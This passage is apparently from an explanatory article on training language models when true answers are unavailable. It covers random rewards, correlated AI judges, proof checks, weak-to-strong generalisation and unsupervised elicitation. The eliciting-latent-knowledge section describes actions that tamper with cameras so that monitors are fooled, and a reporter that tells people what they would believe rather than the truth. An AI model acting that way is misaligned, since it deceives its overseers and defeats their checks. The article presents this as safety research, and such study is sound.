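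Chen and colleagues instead propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right. With true labels, the advantages of the right answers add up to 12 × (1 − 0.75) = 3. Chen and colleagues show that replacing the labels with coin flips reduces this sum by 3 on average. If 8 answers are right, the sum is 4 and the average loss is 4. The loss is smaller and varies less for the stronger model, which could explain why strong models train more smoothly. But in both cases the average loss equals the whole sum, so the calculation doesn't explain why a model would improve.

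### Replications on other models

Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B improved on harder AIME problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no clear progress. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve similarly, although it may have seen the same test problems. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation. But the Llama model's base and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its gain doesn't prove their argument.

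They also cite experiments in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm. The researchers who ran those experiments blame artefacts of the algorithms and the evaluation. The starting scores are another weakness. In an online critique that covers *Spurious Rewards*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the score its untrained version gets with a few worked examples in the prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that meaningless filler text in the prompt could considerably raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training.

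The results for TTRL are also mixed outside the Qwen family. Zuo and colleagues reported gains on Llama and Mistral models, though one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME 2024. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models, the Qwen models improved strongly but most of the others didn't. Wilson and colleagues trained only a Qwen model, so its improvement may come partly from the same habits. Their gradient measurements are less open to this objection, because they include two Llama models and because random rewards showed no consistent agreement with the true update.

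## What justifies a guess at a target that nobody can check?

Data alone can't identify the true value among all those that fit, so every guess at an unchecked target rests on an assumption. Houses that sell for 3.5 on average may be worth 3.5, or they may be worth 3.0 and sell at a premium, and more sales won't show which. Engineers use several assumptions to choose between such values, and some are much easier to test than others.

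### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They split behaviour into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into choices. The planner includes all the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees the choices but not the reward function or the planner.

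Suppose someone always buys tea and never coffee. They may prefer tea and choose well, or prefer coffee and always choose what they like least. They may also have no preference and buy tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same purchases, so we can't tell which is correct by observing more of them. The problem is general because, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

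Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work either. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward function and the planner. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it adds almost nothing to that length, so preferring the shorter program doesn't distinguish a person's values from their opposite. The explanation from habit is close to the shortest possible, because it needs only the behaviour itself and a reward of zero. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human biases is much longer than the habit explanation.

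Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if a learner makes no further assumptions, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they err, and that it can't get these from observation.

Reward models rely on the assumption that raters tend to pick the better answer, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the higher score to the answer they usually choose. If raters tended to pick the worse answer, the same choices would mean that the scores should be reversed. Few people would take this possibility seriously, but the choices alone aren't enough to rule it out.

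### A report of the truth or of what people would believe

A similar problem arises when a model's internal state contains the true value and engineers want to read it out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a program that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever happens. The predictor's internal state may still represent the tampering, so engineers could train a second model, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

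People have to supply the answers for training, so the training data include only situations that people can judge. *Prizes for ELK proposals* distinguishes two reporters that could result. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. They differ only when the footage would fool people, which are the cases for which engineers wanted a reporter. A reward model has the same problem when its raters see only an installation log, as in the earlier example.

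An extra term in the loss could favour the direct translator, but only if the alternatives can't satisfy it too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, and describes a counterexample. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary as much as required without becoming more truthful. This is worst-case reasoning about what a training objective permits, so it doesn't show how often real training would produce a human simulator.

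### Graders who make unrelated mistakes

If several graders make mistakes independently, we can work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree, even when nobody knows any of the right answers. We code "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1, for both the verdicts and the truth. If a grader matches the truth with probability a, the product of its verdict and the truth averages c = 2a − 1. Multiplying two graders' verdicts gives the same result as multiplying their two products with the truth, because the truth squared is always 1. Since the errors are independent, the mean product of the verdicts of graders 1 and 2 is c₁c₂.

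Suppose the mean products are 0.48 for graders 1 and 2, 0.32 for graders 1 and 3, and 0.24 for graders 2 and 3. Then

c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so c₁ = 0.8, and dividing the first two products by 0.8 gives c₂ = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.4. The accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Reversing all three signs also solves the equations and gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. To exclude that solution, we have to assume that the graders do better than chance.

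In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that allows for more than two classes and for graders who make some mistakes more often than others. It starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each grader's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

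The resulting probabilities can serve as training targets. In the example, suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and grader 1 accepts an answer that the other two reject. The odds that the answer is right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.96, so the target would be 0.49, whereas a majority vote would make it 0.

The method fails when graders share mistakes. If all three are copies of one model, every mean product is 1 and the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%, however often they are wrong. Partly shared mistakes also inflate the estimates. For example, three graders with an accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.39 would have mean products of 0.49, and the formula would estimate their accuracy as 0.85.

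That correlation is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine language models from seven developers. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have newer successors. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and classified each by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority of 100 human labels served as the truth. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

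effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With this correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 2.6 effective votes.

The nine judges' vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% by voting. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if they had been independent, we would expect fewer than one. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, since the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

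Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the plain vote, and changed accuracy by less than a point on three other datasets. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so disagreement with the human majority isn't always a mistake. But the nine judges were still worth only two effective votes on a test with definite answers, where they picked the better of two responses. Gupta and Joshi mention another method, which models the influences that judges share. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it as a source of training rewards.

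### Checking a small sample

Shared mistakes become visible if people can check a few cases. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's predictions for all cases and corrects them with a small random sample of true values. The estimated average is

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)),

where f is the prediction, y is the true value, the first sum covers all N cases and the second covers the n checked ones. This is the doubly robust estimator from the loan example, with the same chance of a check for every case.

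Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 200 and find 30 that the judge wrongly accepted and 6 that it wrongly rejected. The correction is (6 − 30)/200 = −0.12, so the estimated accuracy is 68%. This estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 using the 200 checks alone. With a more accurate judge that made 9 wrong acceptances and 1 wrong rejection, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points, and matching that without a judge would take about 800 checks.

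As with the loans, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the cases to check are chosen at random and the checks are correct. But Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, this kind of correction can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

A program can apply the same correction to the gradients in training, but they are noisy if people check only a few cases.

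Other methods mix true and guessed labels without this correction, and their results depend heavily on which cases get the true labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the majority-vote labels that had led to collapse in longer runs. They then allowed true answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six other sets of mathematics problems.

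| Training labels | 1.7B parameters | 4B parameters | 8B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for a chosen 20%, votes only where they seem reliable | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Providing true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. To find out which problems were worth a true answer, the researchers measured the length of the difference between two vectors of GRPO advantages, one computed from the vote and the other from the true answer.

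In one example, four of a model's eight answers to a problem agree on a wrong answer, two are right and two are wrong in other ways. Scoring the answers against the majority vote gives the four an advantage of +1 and the rest −1. Scoring them against the true answer gives the two right ones +1.73 and the rest −0.58. The Euclidean distance between these two sets of advantages is 5.0, close to the maximum of 5.7. It would fall to 2.8 if none of the eight answers were right, because the true advantages would all be zero, and to zero if the vote were right. A true answer is therefore most useful when the vote is wrong but the model sometimes gets the problem right.

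Nobody can compute this gap before obtaining the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activations, the lengths of the answers and how the votes split. The method keeps the votes that are probably right, requests true answers where the predicted gap is largest, and drops the rest of the problems.

Dropping doubtful votes may account for much of the improvement. When the researchers chose problems by the actual gap but kept all the other votes, the smallest model reached only 22.8%, slightly below voting alone. When they chose problems at random, training on the true answers alone worked better than adding votes for the rest. A small checked sample may help mainly by showing which guesses to leave out.

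### Answers that are easier to check than to find

For some problems, a program can recognise a right answer without having one in advance. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. A program can test a sorting routine by running it and checking that the output is in order and contains the original items. He and colleagues note that ordinary text allows a similar check, since a model can reason about what comes next and then compare its prediction with the next word. In each case, the designer assumes that passing the check is the same as being right in the sense they care about.

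Proof checkers apply this idea to mathematics. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines Lean with voting. The model writes eight answers to a problem, and the most common one becomes the candidate. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, answers that match the candidate earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Only one candidate per problem needs a proof, which limits the computation required.

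If the software finds no proof, the candidate may be wrong, or the software may have failed to translate or prove it. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would then stop learning on that problem, so the researchers instead give the unproved candidate no credit and rank the remaining answers by how often each occurs among them.

Suppose four of the eight answers are A, three are B and one is C, and the software can't prove A. After normalisation, each B gets an advantage of +0.84, each A gets −0.02 and C gets −2.42. The update therefore favours B, which has no proof either, and mostly penalises C, which could be the right answer.

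The fallback nevertheless worked well in the experiments. Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
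| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, otherwise the fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

Training with proofs and the fallback worked as well as training with true answers on all three models. Training with proofs alone improved on voting less consistently. The worst combination rewarded the majority answer even after the search for a proof had failed, ignoring that a failed search is some evidence against that answer.

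Less rigorous checks can also help if the program uses them cautiously. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier based on software tools. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Giving extra weight to votes for those answers still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers the verifier rejected made the results worse.

### What the proof is a proof of

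Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. In Chen and colleagues' system, 84.5% of the answers that passed the proof check were right, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language-model judge. The researchers attribute the wrong answers that passed to earlier steps, such as the translation. But the proof check accepted only 88.0% of the right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%.

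Statements published by experts contain such faults too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) used automatic checkers to audit five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checkers flagged 4,833 possible faults, of which a program could confirm 398. Some theorems were false, and others were vacuous, meaning their assumptions contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, so a valid proof shows nothing about the intended problem.

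Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of an ordinary formula. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. A translator who forgets this may write a statement that is easier than the original, or one that nobody can prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that both kinds of fault affect benchmark scores, some raising them and others lowering them.

People can reduce this risk by reading the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than its proof. For many goals, though, nobody can write a formal statement. For example, we have no formal definition of a good summary, so a proof checker can't grade summaries.

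### Training on easy cases and hoping for the hard ones

If people can judge easy cases but not hard ones, they can train a model on the easy ones and hope that it applies the same standard to the rest. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model stood in for the human judge and labelled the training examples, often wrongly. The researchers then trained a much larger model on those labels.

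The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered. If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model would reach 80% when trained on true labels but reaches 70% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. The large models recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

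A student can outperform its teacher because random labelling errors tend to cancel out, as they do when a model is trained on noisy house prices. But if the teacher always mislabels the same kind of case, a capable student can learn that mistake too. The relevance of the experiments therefore depends on whether a small model's mistakes resemble those that people would make on problems too hard for them. Large models have also been trained on a lot of human text about the test tasks, an advantage they may lack on problems that no person has solved.

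More recent studies have trained on easy material and tested directly on hard material. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. They trained it on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to score very different material.

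One task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With activations from Llama 3.1 70B, the probe, which had seen no commands during training, scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was only 67%, and a method that used unlabelled commands could reach 75%. The probe did worse on political statements from a fact-checking website, where its scores matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. The number comparisons couldn't have prevented this, because statements about numbers never set truth against political leaning.

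### Labels that support one another

Another possible ground is that the guesses form a coherent set. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

α × Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

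where α balances the two parts. Suppose the model labels four claims. If it gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the sum is −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each gets 0.5, the sum is −2.77.

The highest sum might come from giving every claim the same label, so the second part of the score penalises contradictions. Two different answers to a question can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A. These rules forbid labelling everything "true", though not labelling everything "false".

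Finding the best set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels. It then resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also often keeps changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a poor starting point, but it does this less as the search continues.

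ICM's results were so good that the researchers at first suspected a mistake and repeated the experiments. Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on true labels at judging whether mathematics solutions and answers about common misconceptions were correct. ICM's labels worked better than those of paid human raters for judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. ICM reached about 80% accuracy at telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, the same as with true labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

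The largest experiment used a reward model trained on ICM's labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with professional human labels, with higher scores on conversation and safety and lower scores on mathematics and programming. Another learned reward model did the scoring, so the comparison did not measure the true value any more directly than the training did.

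Coherence alone can't explain these successes, because reversing every label in a set of comparisons would create no contradictions, and the reversed labels might predict one another equally well. In temporal-difference learning, the estimates must also agree with each other, but real rewards constrain them too. ICM relies instead on the pretrained model's knowledge of what words such as "true" and "helpful" mean, so it can recover a concept only if the model has learned it and the instructions elicit it.

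Wen and colleagues showed this limit with a task designed to be impossible. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun. The instructions asked only which poem was better. Labels based on the sun would have been coherent, but ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the poems or the model indicated this person's taste, and a single labelled pair would have provided more information about it than any amount of searching.

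### Three conditions that defeat such methods

The sun poems are an artificial case, but Canavan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks are unusually favourable to methods like ICM. They changed three conditions that real tasks often don't meet. In place of ICM, they tested a method that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples, then relabels them with its earlier labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested linear probes, trained without labels to find a pattern of activations that gives a claim and its denial opposite scores.

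In the first test, the data contained a feature more prominent than the truth. Each mathematics problem had one right and one wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model. On the political statements, nearly every method followed political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

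Next, the researchers made the training data unbalanced. A developer who wants to detect malicious commands will usually have collected almost only safe ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on those unlabelled sequences scored above 75% in the ranking test. In mathematics, however, probes trained only on wrong solutions did at least as well as those trained on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. Probes trained only on right solutions did clearly worse.

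The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no right answer. The researchers wanted scores near the extremes for the mathematics and near the middle for the opinions. If the scores had been equally extreme for both, mathematics would have accounted for half of the variation. Its actual share stayed below 60% for every method, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. Using these scores as training targets would therefore mean treating opinions as facts.

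Combining methods helped only in some cases. On the political statements, only averaging many probes tracked factual accuracy more than political leaning, but it failed elsewhere. Adding the labelled number comparisons to the unsupervised training didn't reliably solve any of the three problems. The mixture of mathematics and politics is less realistic than the other tests. The study also included no method that fine-tunes the whole model, so ICM followed by fine-tuning could do better.

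Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they kept true labels for the test cases. A developer using such a method to find misconduct that people can't recognise would have none, and the scores could look confident and coherent while tracking the wrong feature. The researchers recommend testing new methods on data that has known answers and reproduces the difficulties of the intended task, but they warn that a method that passes could still fail on a difficulty nobody thought to include.
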